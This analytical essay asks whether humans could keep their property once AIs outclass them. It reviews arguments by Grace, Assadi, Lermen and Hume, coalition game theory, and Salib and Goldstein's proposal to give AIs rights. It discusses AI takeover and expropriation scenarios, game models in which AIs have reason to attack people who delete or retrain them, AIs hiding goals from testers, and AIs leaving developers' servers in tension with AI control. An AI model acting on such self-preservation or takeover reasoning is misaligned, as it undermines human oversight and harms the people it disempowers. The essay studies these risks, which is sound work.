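Nobody owns those stars yet, so anyone who expects them to become valuable has a reason to arrive first. Economists call this the racing problem. Haddock and Kiesling explain that when several people may legitimately take something, each spends resources to get it before the others do. This spending creates nothing, since the prize would have existed anyway, and their total spending can equal or exceed the prize's value.

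Suppose an asteroid is worth 100 and each expedition costs 10 and has the same chance of arriving first. With five expeditions, each pays 10 for a one-in-five chance of winning 100, so others have reason to join. They stop joining at ten, when the expeditions together cost 100, the whole value of the asteroid. This outcome depends on the claimants being alike. A claimant who can mount the same expedition for 4 still gains 6 on average. According to *Endogenous First-Possession Property Rights in Open-Access Resources*, identical users wasted all the gains this way in early economic models of open access, but later theory and observation found that some gains survive.

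The waste could be much larger in space. *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, describes claimants "burning the cosmic commons", or using up resources to launch more probes and push them closer to the speed of light. The claimants would reach more territory sooner but have fewer resources left to use. Forethought acknowledges that the size of the loss is unclear, because nobody knows whether a civilisation could quickly harvest most of a star's energy for this purpose.

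The obvious remedy is to agree on who owns what before anyone sets off, but someone would then have to enforce the agreement across enormous distances. *Open-Access Losses and Delay in the Assignment of Property Rights* finds that on Earth, governments and users typically adopt formal property rights over natural resources late, after considerable waste. With stars, that waste would be permanent, because spent fuel can't be replenished the way a fishery sometimes can.

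### Would satisfied people stop competing?

People who already had everything they wanted might not race for asteroids. John Maynard Keynes's 1930 essay "Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren" considers a version of this idea. It distinguishes the needs people feel whatever their neighbours have from the needs they feel only because meeting them puts them above their neighbours. Keynes expected economic growth to satisfy the first kind but thought the second might be insatiable.

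Surveys give his suspicion some support. In *Is More Always Better?* (1998), Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked people at the Harvard School of Public Health to choose between two worlds with the same prices. In one they would earn $50,000 while others earned $25,000, and in the other they would earn $100,000 while others earned $200,000. About half chose the lower income that put them ahead of others. Erzo Luttmer's *Neighbors as Negatives* (2005) used survey answers about people's actual lives and found that, at a given income, Americans reported being less happy where their neighbours earned more.

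The $50,000 that Solnick and Hemenway's respondents could give up was hypothetical, and they cared much less about being ahead of others when the question concerned holiday time. People can also compete for rank without owning anything, as chess players do. Kop hopes that society will learn to separate property from status, though he calls that change "a quantum leap". The evidence suggests that people would still compete if goods were plentiful, but not that they would always compete over property.

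Competition could continue even if some people were satisfied. Trammell and Patel argue that once almost all income comes from investments, people who persistently save more than others will keep pulling ahead. Those who stop accumulating because they have enough would hold a shrinking share of the world's resources, with the rest going to the people still competing.

AI systems might have goals that no amount of resources could satisfy. A person gets little from a second dinner, but an agent built to prove as many theorems as possible would value the billionth as much as the first, and each proof would take some energy and computing power. Even an agent that wanted only to keep one painting safe forever could always use more resources to guard against increasingly unlikely dangers. Designers might avoid such goals or set a point at which an agent stops, but a few unbounded agents would be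 enough to sustain a race for resources. Forethought worries that an open race would favour "locust" values, whose holders want only to acquire and consume.

### Which norms would weaken

Abundance would probably weaken the norms that protect ordinary, replaceable things. If someone took one of the woman's chairs, she might mind about as much as people now mind losing a pen, unless she was attached to that chair or the person had broken in to get it. She would have more reason to insist on her claim to the plot if other people wanted the location. Rules about who may use electricity, water, minerals, computing capacity and resources in space would become stricter, although some might be quotas or shared rules like the beaver boss's rather than private titles. Proof of origin would matter more for paintings and urns, since a perfect copy could be passed off as the original.

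The value of a shareholder's stake would depend on what the company owned. A firm that made chairs would have little to protect once anyone could make them, while a firm with power stations and good land would still own things everyone else needed. Both the reasons to enforce property rules and a powerful party's reasons to break them would be strongest for those assets.

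## Would AIs that do not care about people leave their property alone?

Suppose that AIs do all the work, are indifferent to people, and have no built-in rule against theft. The woman with the house and the shares would then contribute nothing that anyone needs. Katja Grace and Guive Assadi have both argued that such AIs might still leave her property alone, for reasons that have little to do with her.

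### Why it is hard to break ranks

In 2010 Grace considered a calculation that suggests a powerful AI would steal from people, but objected that it describes one AI dealing with one person and may not hold for many of each. In the calculation, stealing is profitable if the property is worth more than the cost of stealing it plus whatever its owner would have produced with it. Once machines outperform people at everything, the owner's output hardly counts, and a powerful enough AI could steal at almost no cost.

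Where there is no law, the strongest coalition takes what it wants until a stronger one forms. Everyone loses something in the fighting, but it continues because the coalition on top gains more than it loses. Grace describes law as a large group's commitment to side with victims, which ends this cycle even if the victim is weak. If a hundred equally powerful AIs have made this commitment, one that seizes the woman's plot has to face the other ninety-nine, even though she could not have stopped it herself.

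Suppose eleven of the hundred AIs want to plunder human owners. They must secretly recruit forty more to reach a majority, and any AI they approach might inform the rest. If each approach carried a 5 percent risk of exposure (an illustrative figure), the chance of recruiting all forty in secret would be 0.95<sup>40</sup>, or about 13 percent. The plotters' odds improve if a few of them hold most of the power. Grace noted that three agents who together matched everyone else would find a takeover much easier to organise than millions would.

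But AIs could also openly debate abolishing human titles and vote to do it. Grace defines "law" narrowly and would say such a vote breaks it by letting one group dominate another, but her definition wouldn't stop anyone from voting. Her second reason does apply to open votes. Once a majority has plundered one minority, its members have learned that others will join in, which makes the next plunder easier to organise. Many who could have joined the first majority should therefore expect to be in a later minority.

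She also looked for evidence that law protects people whom the majority wouldn't mind robbing. Nobody organises to rob the elderly, but compassion could explain that. Criminals, hated minorities and the dead are better test cases. Her impression was that such groups usually fare much better than they would without law, though she said she had not looked into it extensively.

### The fear of being next

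Assadi builds his case on Grace's second reason. He treats secure property as a focal point, an arrangement that each party adopts because it expects the others to, much as British drivers keep left because other drivers do. As in his example of Alaska, an AI that helped to rob people would have to worry about its own property, and it would find less to buy because others would work and invest less. This argument doesn't depend on the AIs liking the woman or wanting her labour.

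In his interview with Assadi, Filan doubted that the case of Alaska applies to idle people living among AIs. The other states might leave Alaskans alone because Alaskans work, could put up a fight and resemble everyone else. Idle people would have none of these protections, so an AI might see no reason to expect the same treatment.

Assadi answered that AIs go out of date too. He imagined weak, middling and strong AIs working together. One day the weak ones will have no useful work left, but they will still own what they saved. If the AIs have by then established that anyone may rob the useless, the weak AIs will be as vulnerable to robbery as people were before them. Wills work in a similar way. The dead can't punish anyone who ignores their wishes, but the living enforce wills partly because they want their own enforced after they die.

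People know that they will die, however, whereas an AI might expect upgrades to keep it useful indefinitely. Filan suggested that designers would probably make AIs easy to upgrade, which evolution never did for human brains. Assadi replied that people might be upgradable too. He added that even after engineering had reached its physical limits, changing tastes and social arrangements could make a particular AI obsolete.

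Assadi thinks that even the very best AIs, which might never fear obsolescence, would hesitate to seize people's property, because weaker AIs that expected to be next might strike or demand higher wages. Filan imagined top AIs that do 60 percent of the work while weaker ones do the other 40 percent. He pointed out that the top AIs could seize the weaker ones' computers and run copies of themselves on them, whereas a conqueror of Alaska could not turn Alaskans into copies of himself. Assadi replied that the weaker AIs could wreck their own computers first, since computers are easier to destroy than land. He also expects small, cheap models to remain the best choice for simple repetitive tasks, so the top AIs would have to build replacements for the ones they had killed.

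### Three cases from history

Assadi's main evidence that mass expropriation ruins an economy comes from Soviet Russia. He says that between 1918 and 1921 the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation, requisitioned peasants' crops and eliminated private trade, under a policy called War Communism. He told Filan that industrial output fell by 80 percent, urban wages by about two-thirds and the grain harvest by 40 percent, and that Moscow and what is now St Petersburg lost almost 60 percent of their population. He acknowledges that the First World War and a civil war were also damaging the economy, so expropriation can't have caused all of the decline.

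A larger difficulty is that the Bolsheviks were taking from the people who grew the food and ran the factories. Peasants who expect soldiers to take their surplus have little reason to grow one. The woman produces nothing, so taking her shares would not directly reduce production. War Communism is therefore decent evidence that AIs would regret robbing productive AIs, but it is little evidence that they would regret robbing idle people, unless AIs took the robbery as a warning that they could be robbed too.

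The removal of the Cherokees from Georgia is a closer analogy. Assadi contrasts Thomas Jefferson's policy with Andrew Jackson's. Jefferson wanted the Cherokees to take up modern farming, after which they would need much less land and the government could take most of the rest. Jackson broke the deal and sent them to Oklahoma, which Assadi attributes to racist ideology and to the government's inability to keep settlers off Cherokee land. He argues that removal was a mistake even from a selfish point of view, because other tribes stopped believing American offers and the later wars cost more.

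He told Filan that he is not an expert on this history, but his account of it raises two problems for his argument. First, Jefferson's policy, which he calls economically rational though not just, would have left the Cherokees with perhaps a tenth of their land. An AI that treated the woman this way might take her shares and let her keep the house. Second, the trouble he describes came from the remaining victims. His theory predicts that white Americans would have started to worry about their own deeds, but they went on buying and selling land. The Cherokees had also signed treaties and adopted farming and a government on the American model, so they had partly joined the settlers' legal system before they lost their land.

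Assadi considers Tasmania the most plausible case in which taking everything served the takers' interests. By his account, rising seas cut the island off about 12,000 years ago, and its small population gradually lost many technologies, though he notes that scholars dispute some of the details. British settlers fought scattered family bands in the early nineteenth century and sent the survivors to a penal colony, where they gradually died out, though a mixed community descends from Tasmanian women and seal hunters. He thinks AI would be different because the Tasmanians had no authorities the settlers could negotiate with, the gap in capability was enormous, and the two peoples had never shared a system of property. When Filan suggested that the gap between AIs and people would eventually become just as large, Assadi agreed but expected the two to have shared a property system for a very long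 time by then. His hopes therefore depend on that system still restraining AIs once people are as weak as the Tasmanians were, and the Cherokee case suggests it might not.

### How much would each AI gain?

A small calculation shows when the fear of being next would be enough to stop AIs from taking people's property. Suppose people own a share *s* of all wealth and AIs own the rest. If the AIs take everything people have and divide it in proportion to what each already owns, every AI's wealth is multiplied by 1/(1 − *s*). Suppose the taking also adds a probability *q* that a given AI will later lose everything in another round. Its expected wealth after the taking is then (1 − *q*)/(1 − *s*) times its present wealth, so an AI that cares only about its expected wealth will abstain when *q* is larger than *s*.

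| Share of wealth that people own | Gain to each AI from taking it | Added risk of losing everything that would deter the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 1% | more than 1% |
| 10% | about 11% | more than 10% |
| 50% | 100% | more than 50% |
| 90% | 900% | more than 90% |

A general loss of output works in the same way. If taking people's property permanently shrank the economy by more than the share people owned, the AIs would end up poorer even if nobody ever robbed the AIs. A small fall in investment would be enough if people owned 1 percent, but if they owned half, the economy would have to shrink by half. That is less than Assadi's figure for Russian industry but far more than anyone should expect from robbing people who produce nothing.

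The protection is therefore weakest while people own a lot. At present they own practically everything and AIs can't legally own anything, so an AI could gain a great deal by seizing property without risking any of its own. Salib and Goldstein argue on related grounds that today's law leaves people and AIs in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best to attack whatever the other does. Assadi expects people's share of property to fall over time even if nobody steals anything, because AIs will earn more than people and invest their earnings. The danger is greatest if AIs become able to win a fight while that share is still large.

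If total wealth grew a thousandfold, even a 1 percent share would be worth ten times all the wealth that exists today. An AI would also gain a lot in absolute terms by taking that share, but this doesn't change the result as long as the AI values its possible losses on the same scale as its gains.

The calculation assumes that all the AIs take part. If only the top AIs in Filan's example took part, and they held 60 percent of the wealth, the weaker AIs 39 percent and people 1 percent, robbing people would increase the top AIs' wealth by about 1.7 percent. Robbing the weaker AIs would increase it by 65 percent. The weaker AIs would therefore have a very good reason to want strong rules against theft, but rules that protected only AIs would serve them just as well.

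### One AI or several

Grace and Assadi both acknowledge that their arguments don't apply to a singleton, which has no majority to fear and doesn't need anyone else's investment. Yudkowsky and Soares think a breakthrough could plausibly let one AI dominate its competitors, though they consider this a hard call. They add that several AIs might choose to merge, or to build a single successor that represents all their goals, so a world with many AIs could still end up with one.

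Assadi thinks a sudden leap by one AI is unlikely. He relies on a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth in which AI systems do the research that improves AI software. The outcome depends on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of total research effort. If *r* is above 1, progress speeds up explosively, and if it is below 1, progress fizzles out. He gives even odds that *r* was above 1 in recent years. But researchers had more chips and data each year during that period, and an explosion would happen too fast for anyone to build many new chips. The AIs would also have to generate their own data, and while an AI can discover new facts about chess just by thinking, it can't discover new facts about geography that way. He therefore puts the chance of such an explosion at 5 to 10 percent. This is his personal judgement, last edited in January 2026, and he calls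 the underlying estimates of *r* extremely noisy.

If several AIs remain, political theory gives some support to the idea that fear of becoming the next target restrains them. *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2008) studies groups in which no institution can hold members to their promises. A ruling coalition lasts only if it can defeat any challenger and no part of it can break away and rule without the others. *Coalition Formation in Political Games* (2006), by the same economists, finds that under simple majority rule, coalitions of three can last but coalitions of two almost never do.

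For example, three AIs with powers of 5, 4 and 3 would all survive. Any two of them could expel the third, but the stronger of the two could then expel the weaker. The weaker one foresees this and refuses to join in. Since every pair has a weaker member, no pair forms to expel the third. In related work on juntas, Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that rulers who look far enough ahead often leave their colleagues in place for this reason.

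If people join the group with a power of 0.1, the three AIs can expel them and remain as safe from one another as before, because people played no part in the standoff. If there were instead only two AIs, with powers of 5 and 4, and people had a power of 2, each party would be weaker than the other two combined, and the weaker AI would need people as a counterweight to the stronger one. In this model, the fear of being expelled next protects a party only if removing it would make another expulsion more likely. Assadi uses the point about obsolete AIs to try to show that removing people would have this effect even if their power were negligible, but the argument depends on expectations, and the model includes only power.

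### A club for AIs only

Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that people never recognised the property of dodos, and until fairly recently often ignored the property of people from other cultures. Two AIs could agree to respect each other's property without agreeing that most of the Earth belongs to a third party who couldn't resist much.

They also expect AIs to have better evidence about one another than a record of how each treats people. One AI might inspect another's mind to see whether it intends to steal. If that proved too hard, the two could redesign themselves to be easier to read, or jointly supervise the building of a new AI that both trusted to represent them. People couldn't join such a deal, because they couldn't tell a trustworthy design from a deceptive one. The juntas hold together only because their members can't make binding promises to one another, so being able to make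 them would also end the standoff among the three AIs.

Assadi replies that even perfectly rational parties fail to reach agreements when they have private information or can't bind their future selves. Neural networks are opaque even to themselves, and a jointly built enforcer might contain a back door that the less skilled partner can't find. These are good reasons to doubt that AIs would act as one agent. But the members of an AI-only club only have to trust each other enough to treat robbing people as separate from robbing each other.

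Assadi responds to this more modest version by arguing that parties of very different sophistication already share one property system. Amazon uses legal and technical devices that a man selling ice cream on the beach could never follow, yet it doesn't confiscate his ice cream, so an owner needn't understand everything a stronger party does to keep his property. However, Amazon is subject to courts and police that it didn't create and that would side with the ice cream man, whereas AIs would be both the companies and the police.

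He also doesn't accept that animals are a fair comparison. Borrowing a point from Grace, he says that people don't trade with ants because ants can't understand an offer. If ants could, people would hire them to clean the insides of pipes. People do understand offers, so AIs could trade with them.

Filan raised pigs as a harder case. A pig has some sense that it doesn't want to die, and people kill pigs without worrying that they are setting a bad example for future AIs. Assadi agreed that this worry isn't stopping anyone, and he gave two explanations. One was that pigs take no part in any mutual rule against killing. The other was that most people have never thought about AI successors, whereas AIs will know that better AIs are coming. The first explanation is reasonable, but the second is less convincing, because people who work on the risks of AI have thought about successors a great deal,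 and Filan's impression was that most of them still eat meat.

### Where the line falls

Grace herself identified the main weakness in the argument from precedent. If society divides cleanly into AIs and people, an AI that proposes robbing people can expect other AIs to join in, so it has less reason to fear punishment. The AIs also have less reason to fear being robbed next, because there may be no equally obvious way to divide them into groups, which makes robbing people look like a special case.

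In the calculation above, a clear line lowers *q*, the added risk that the robbers will later lose their own property. If *q* falls to zero, an AI gains by taking human property however small the human share is. Assadi's argument is therefore weakest where it depends on AIs regarding people as owners like themselves.

Grace's remedy was to blur the line between people and robots. She thought people would be safer among a vast range of robots and human-robot mixtures, with trade and friendship between the two groups, and she warned against giving them separate laws from the start. Assadi agrees that the danger is greatest when a sharply defined and very powerful society of AIs suddenly meets human society. He doubts that "AIs against humans" would be the natural division if both worked in mixed organisations, since most possible ways of dividing the world never lead to war. But he thinks people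 could make it the natural division by denying AIs all rights, and he cites massacres during slave revolts.

Financial institutions could make human and AI property even harder to separate. If a pension fund held shares for people and AIs together, an AI that wanted to cancel only the human holdings would have to trace them through the fund's accounts, and every AI with money in the fund would see it happen. A separate register of human shareholders would make the same theft much easier. The woman's house is harder to mix with anyone else's property, though an AI might hold a mortgage on it.

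### Owners too weak to resist

Simon Lermen puts the case against human owners more bluntly. He describes property rights as entries in government databases that people with enough power already ignore. The Aztecs were rich and militarily inferior, and the Spanish took their gold. An AI with the power to keep the universe for itself would hardly hand it to a species that had built it by trial and error, and a pact among several AIs would give people nothing because they wouldn't be parties to it. (He adds that an AI could also talk people into signing their property away, which would need no force at all.)

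Assadi told Filan that conquerors have seldom taken everything. The Aztec royal family entered the Spanish nobility, and the city of Tlaxcala kept some of its land. Some Indian royal houses kept estates throughout British rule and lost them only in 1948. He also tells a story in which the Mongols planned to kill the population of China and turn the country into pasture, until an adviser, Yelü Chucai, persuaded them to leave the Chinese at work and tax them.

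His examples show that Lermen's example is too simple, but they give idle owners little reassurance. The Spanish kept the Aztec royals because people were used to obeying them, and Tlaxcala had been Spain's ally. The Mongols spared the Chinese because they could tax what the Chinese produced. People who did no work would have nothing to tax except their property, and AIs wouldn't need a human nobility to govern an economy that ran without human workers.

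In the *Enquiry*, Hume reaches the same conclusion through a philosophical argument. He imagines creatures who live among us and can reason, but are so weak in body and mind that they could never make us feel their resentment. He thinks we would owe them gentle treatment but not justice, and they could have no property we were bound to respect: "Our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions". Property rules are useful only where breaking them has bad consequences for those who break them, and robbing these creatures would have none for us. Annette Baier, in *Hume on Resentment*, stresses that such creatures could obey, give up their possessions and resent their inferior status, but would have no part in the conventions that create rights.

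Philosophers have usually worried about what this means for people who can't contribute to society, such as infants and people with severe disabilities. Sugden (2019), in *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerablity Objection*, defends Hume by arguing that he didn't regard duties of humanity as weaker than duties of justice. A father's duty to look after his children is as strict as a debtor's duty to repay, and in Hume's day the law obliged every parish to support the destitute out of local property taxes. The two kinds of duty differ in the feelings that produce them. Zagorac, in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, concludes that the protection is still insufficient.

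Sugden's defence would not help if people became the weak creatures and AIs the strong ones. Hume bases duties of humanity on sympathy, which these AIs lack, and duties of justice on mutual advantage, which requires people to have something to offer or some way to retaliate. On his theory, indifferent AIs would therefore have no reason to respect the property of people who were truly too weak to do either.

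Hume does suggest two ways in which people might not be so powerless. Europeans in America, he writes, were "tempted" to imagine that the Indians could not resist them, and threw off all restraints of justice and even of humanity. Sugden observes that Hume never explains why this treatment was unjust as well as inhumane. One possible explanation is that the Europeans were mistaken, since the Indians could and did fight back. Assadi similarly points to insurgencies in which the weaker side lost but did a lot of damage. The more wealth AIs built up, the more of it people could destroy, unless the AIs also became better at guarding it.

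In his other example, Hume says that men in every country are strong enough together to deny women all property, but that women can commonly "break the confederacy" by dividing the men. People might likewise divide AIs if some AIs profited from dealing with people and sided with them against the other AIs. However, the women in Hume's example succeed by charm, and an indifferent AI would need a commercial reason to side with people.

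### What the answer depends on

The speed of progress matters because it determines whether the human share of wealth falls before or after AIs become able to take that wealth by force. Assadi expects slow integration because an AI may far exceed people at some tasks and fail at others that any person could do. On this view, people and AIs will need each other for a long time, and AIs will sign contracts under human law. If AIs' weaker abilities caught up within a few months, there would be no such period of mutual dependence, and there would probably also be fewer rivals and a sharper line between AIs and people.

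Having more AIs would make it harder to assemble a majority for expropriation, but it would also make it more likely that at least one would try. Filan asked what would happen if each AI had a 0.5 percent chance of attempting some expropriation, since after the first attempt the others would have less reason to hold back. If the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 39 percent among a hundred AIs and about 92 percent among five hundred. Assadi called this "somewhat concerning" and replied that AIs might police one another. That would depend on whether they had an interest in stopping a theft that did not affect them.

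The effect of easier coordination is harder to predict, because a technique that let AIs verify each other's promises would help them enforce property rules but also help them agree to exclude people from those rules' protection. The outcome for human owners depends on whether they can use the technique too. If AIs can also make reliable promises to people, an owner could at least buy protection while she still has something to offer.

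Assadi told Filan that he would put the risk of an outcome such as human extinction or enslavement at roughly 5 to 10 percent if AIs had property rights, and perhaps twice that if they did not. These figures leave out smaller losses. Even if AIs had property rights, he expects that wars and revolutions would continue and that some people would lose their property in them.

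## Would human owners be safer if AIs could own property too?

If people are robbed, an AI that owns nothing has no reason to worry that it will be next. The law currently lets no AI own anything. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose giving capable AIs the right to make contracts, to hold property and to sue anyone who wrongfully harms them or takes what is theirs. Companies already have these rights without being people. Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, propose this because they think it would make people safer, and they don't argue that AIs are conscious or deserve anything.

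Salib and Goldstein have in mind AIs of middling power, which might win or lose a fight with people. People can switch off a weak system and can't threaten an overwhelmingly strong one, so rights would make little difference in either case. Salib and Goldstein also assume that these middling AIs can plan and predict what people will do, and that they want at least some things that people don't.

### The game without rights

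Under current law, a company may delete or retrain its AI whenever it likes. It often has reason to, since a system that shares 80 percent of its owner's goals is worth much more than one that shares 40 percent. An AI that is deleted or retrained achieves few of its original goals, so it has reason to resist. If it resists, the state will side with the company, which gives the AI a reason to disable people in general and not just its owner.

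Salib and Goldstein model this as a two-player game in which people and AIs can each attack or ignore the other. A human attack includes shutting an AI down or retraining it, and an AI attack is any attempt to disempower people permanently. The AIs' payoff comes first in each cell.

| | People attack | People ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AIs ignore** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

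If people ignore the AIs, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by leaving people alone. If people attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking too and nothing otherwise. Attacking is better for the AIs either way, and the same is true for people. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if neither had attacked.

The numbers are invented, and only their order matters. That order depends on the assumptions that the winner gains from war, that attacking is better than being attacked, and that a two-sided war destroys more than a one-sided one. Salib and Goldstein accept that other games might fit the situation, and they chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape. Threatening AIs with punishment doesn't help, because an AI that already expects to be deleted has nothing to lose.

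### Why a right not to be harmed does little

A more obvious reform would forbid companies to delete or retrain an AI without good reason but still let them decide what it works on. In the model, people can then either exploit AIs or ignore them. If people exploit the AIs and the AIs obey, the AIs get 1,500 and people get 3,500. The AIs prefer that to the 1,000 they would get by fighting, and people prefer it to the 3,000 they would get by ignoring the AIs, so there is peace.

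This peace is fragile. Suppose a one-sided attack is worth *T* to people, and the new right transfers *t* of that to the AIs. The AIs will obey only if *t* is more than 1,000, and people will prefer exploiting AIs to ignoring them only if *T* − *t* is more than 3,000, so *T* must be above 4,000. Salib and Goldstein show that if *T* is 3,999 instead of 5,000, no version of the right works. Oddly, it would also be dangerous for people to stop exploiting the AIs, because the AIs would then do better by attacking.

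AIs might also doubt that people would honour the right. People would be providing whatever the right gives to AIs, and they would be tempted to withdraw it, especially if they saw AIs growing stronger and wanted to act while they still could.

### How trade changes the game

Trade can make both sides better off. In Salib and Goldstein's example, a seller values some goods at 1 and a buyer values them at 6. A sale at a price of 3 leaves each with a payoff of 3, compared with 1 each if they don't trade. Without courts, a party that cheats gets 5 and the victim gets nothing, so nobody trades. If the victim can sue, cheating yields only 2, so both sides do better by keeping their word.

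People and AIs couldn't sign a contract not to attack each other, because if either side broke it there would be no court left to hear the case. But they could make ordinary bargains, such as trading computer time for a vaccine. In a game that models this choice, each exchange earns each side a payoff of 3 and they can trade again the next day, whereas an attack ends the game. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has earned slightly more than the 5,000 it could have gained by attacking.

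This result needs both sides to be patient. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, which means counting later gains for less than immediate ones. They also fix an attacker's total at 5,000 whenever it attacks, as if it had to give back its earlier profits. A real AI would keep those profits and compare the gain from attacking with the value of future trade. If each round counts for a fraction *d* less than the one before, an endless series of 3s is worth 3/*d*, which is more than 5,000 only if *d* is below 0.06 percent. That allows a discount of about 20 percent a year if rounds are daily, which seems easy to satisfy, but yearly rounds would require almost perfect patience. *d* also has to include any chance that trade will end for some other reason.

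Trade also can't be relied on to keep the peace if both sides know when it will end. If they know that trade will become worthless in a particular year, each expects an attack then and wants to strike a little earlier, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier date. In episode 44 of his podcast, Filan put this problem to Salib, pointing out that engineers can improve AIs much faster than anyone can improve people. Salib agreed that a predictable end in the near future would probably bring the conflict forward to the present, but he thought a very distant end might not matter.

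Even if all these conditions hold, both trade and mutual attack are stable outcomes, because attacking is still each side's best reply if it expects the other to attack. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a hare if they doubt the others. Granting AIs rights while they are still weak enough to dominate could help, because people would be giving up something valuable to show that they mean to cooperate.

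The model leaves out that a victorious AI could put captured land and computers to work, so its gains would keep growing just as the gains from trade do. Trade has to be worth more to the AI than those gains too, so people would have to contribute something that an AI that controlled everything would need more resources to supply for itself.

Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence that trade reduces violence among people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a history of trading with each other have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. These findings are encouraging, but the people studied all had work to offer and some ability to fight.

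### Would AIs want to hire people?

Salib and Goldstein concede that their argument fails if people have nothing AIs want. But they argue that human labour could stay useful even after AIs become better at every task, because of comparative advantage. For example, Alice, a tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour, could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, needs a full hour and charges $300. Alice is better at the job but should still hire Betty, since doing it herself would cost her $500 in lost billing.

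An AI could be in Alice's position. Salib and Goldstein imagine one that wants above all to discover prime numbers, of which there are infinitely many. If it is short of computer chips, every chip it uses to steer a maintenance robot is one it can't use to look for primes. It might therefore give people energy or a new medicine in exchange for looking after its servers.

The argument depends on which resource the AI is short of. People can live without advanced chips but not without energy. An AI short of energy would rather do the maintenance itself, because it could do so with less energy than a person needs. Salib and Goldstein accept that it would then have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people starve. They suggest that a more capable AI might end the shortage by developing fusion power. That could help for a while, but an economy that kept growing fast would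 run short of energy again.

Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee a living wage. Suppose an hour of a person's work saves an AI a tenth of an hour on a chip worth $2 an hour. The AI will pay at most 20 cents. As AIs improve, an hour on the chip may become more valuable, which raises that limit, but the AI may also need less time to do the person's job, which lowers it. Filan said wages might be too low to live on, and that a very advanced AI might find it more trouble to explain a job to a person than to do it. Salib agreed that either could happen and said economists should study when they would.

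Useful workers also don't always get to keep their property. Slaveholders wanted the labour of the people they enslaved, and took it by force. Comparative advantage gives an AI a reason to want people to work, but the reason to pay them has to come from the cost of coercing them.

### Assadi's version and the incentive for developers

Assadi expects AIs with property to leave idle people alone, even if the AIs have no use for human labour, because robbing them would set a precedent that could threaten the robbers. Even an AI that wanted only paperclips could take a job, invest its wages and buy paperclips, and might find that safer than a revolution it could lose.

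Assadi also argues that AI rights would reward companies for solving alignment. A company that owns its AI takes everything the AI earns. If the AI owned its wages, the company could recover its costs only by training an AI that wanted to pay it back, and he thinks only an aligned AI would. Salib and Goldstein, by contrast, take the degree of alignment as given.

This argument has some merit. Companies already prefer aligned AIs, but they can make do with a flawed one by monitoring it and retraining it when it misbehaves. If AIs had rights that limited monitoring and retraining, a company would depend more on the AI's own motives and would have more reason to get them right before release.

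But the company would be rewarded for repayment, and an AI could pay its debts scrupulously while being indifferent to everyone except its creditor. It could also be so devoted to the company that it cheated other people to send it more money. A selfish AI might pay too, for as long as it needed the company's computers or wanted a good credit record. And an AI that expected to be freed if it seemed willing to pay would have a reason to seem willing during training. This concern is realistic, since Salib and Goldstein cite experiments in which models hid unwanted goals from their testers.

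Compulsory repayment would weaken the incentive to align AIs. Salib suggested to Filan that an AI might owe its maker about 15 or 20 percent of its revenue until investors had received a hundred times their money. Companies would then have a reason to keep building AIs, but a court could collect from a misaligned AI as easily as from an aligned one. Salib thought that without such a debt, companies would probably move to another country or stop building AIs that qualified for rights. Filan observed that the proposal might in practice work as a pause on AI development.

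Assadi's two arguments are also in tension. An AI that willingly hands over all its wages never builds up the property that is supposed to make it cautious about robbing people. If it keeps most of its wages, it has more at stake but is less profitable to create. He needs AIs that pay enough to attract investors and still keep enough to fear expropriation. Such AIs are possible, but the company that creates them is interested in the payments, so it has little reason to let them keep more.

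### Could AIs trust the promise?

People who can grant AIs property rights can also take them away. Salib told Filan that if a company's chief executive emptied an AI's digital wallet today, the law would treat the coins as the company's. A new law could forbid this, but a later government could repeal it or tax AIs so heavily that their property was worth nothing.

Salib and Goldstein answer that confiscation would deprive people of the benefits of future trade. Foreign companies and immigrants who can't vote still own property securely in many countries, and governments seldom tax them to ruin, because the country would lose their business. That is a fair reply if the people who confiscate also bear the loss, but one of their footnotes describes a case where the confiscators didn't. The Portuguese Inquisition seized the assets of Jewish merchants, and foreign traders became reluctant to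 deal with Portugal. The king and nobles could do little about it because the Church acted on its own.

The temptation to confiscate the AIs' property would also grow with their share of all wealth, just as an AI's temptation to rob people depends on how much people own. The AIs would anticipate this.

Salib and Goldstein themselves weaken the promise when they discuss how it could go wrong. They expect people to unite against AIs after an attempted takeover, and they say that overriding rights granted for human safety would raise fewer moral problems than overriding human rights. They mean this to reassure readers who worry that rights would be irreversible. But an AI reading the passage would learn that its property depended on the good behaviour of other AIs it might have no control over.

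### Who is the owner when copies are free?

Suppose an AI borrows money, copies itself a thousand times and gives its savings to one of the copies. Does the lender have a claim against that copy? If the developer then changes the original's goals, does the changed system still owe the debt? Salib and Goldstein leave open how to count AIs, though they would deny AIs a right to copy themselves without oversight. Salib told Filan that he and Goldstein were studying whether corporate law could help.

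The law could probably register an account with its own assets and hold that account responsible for anything an AI did in its name, much as a company's debts stay with the company even if its whole staff changes. A lender would know which account to sue, although AIs might still leave debts in empty accounts, as people do with shell companies.

An account wouldn't show how the copies would behave in a conflict. Salib and Goldstein think that copies with identical goals that can coordinate are best treated as one decision-maker, and that the first such system might be the only one that matters. This fits their two-player model but weakens Assadi's argument, which needs many owners who are wary of one another. If a million copies all want the same theorems proved, a copy that loses its computers to another copy loses nothing it cares about. The number of registered owners could therefore be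 enormous without making anyone's property safer.

### Correction and shutdown

Salib accepted that AIs couldn't really bargain if a company could direct all their time or switch them off for dealing with someone else. The rights would therefore have to include some protection against shutdown. Filan pointed out that an AI could then legally leave its developer's servers, though hacking them would still be illegal. He asked what would happen to "AI control", the practice of monitoring AIs closely enough to stop them doing damage even if they are misaligned.

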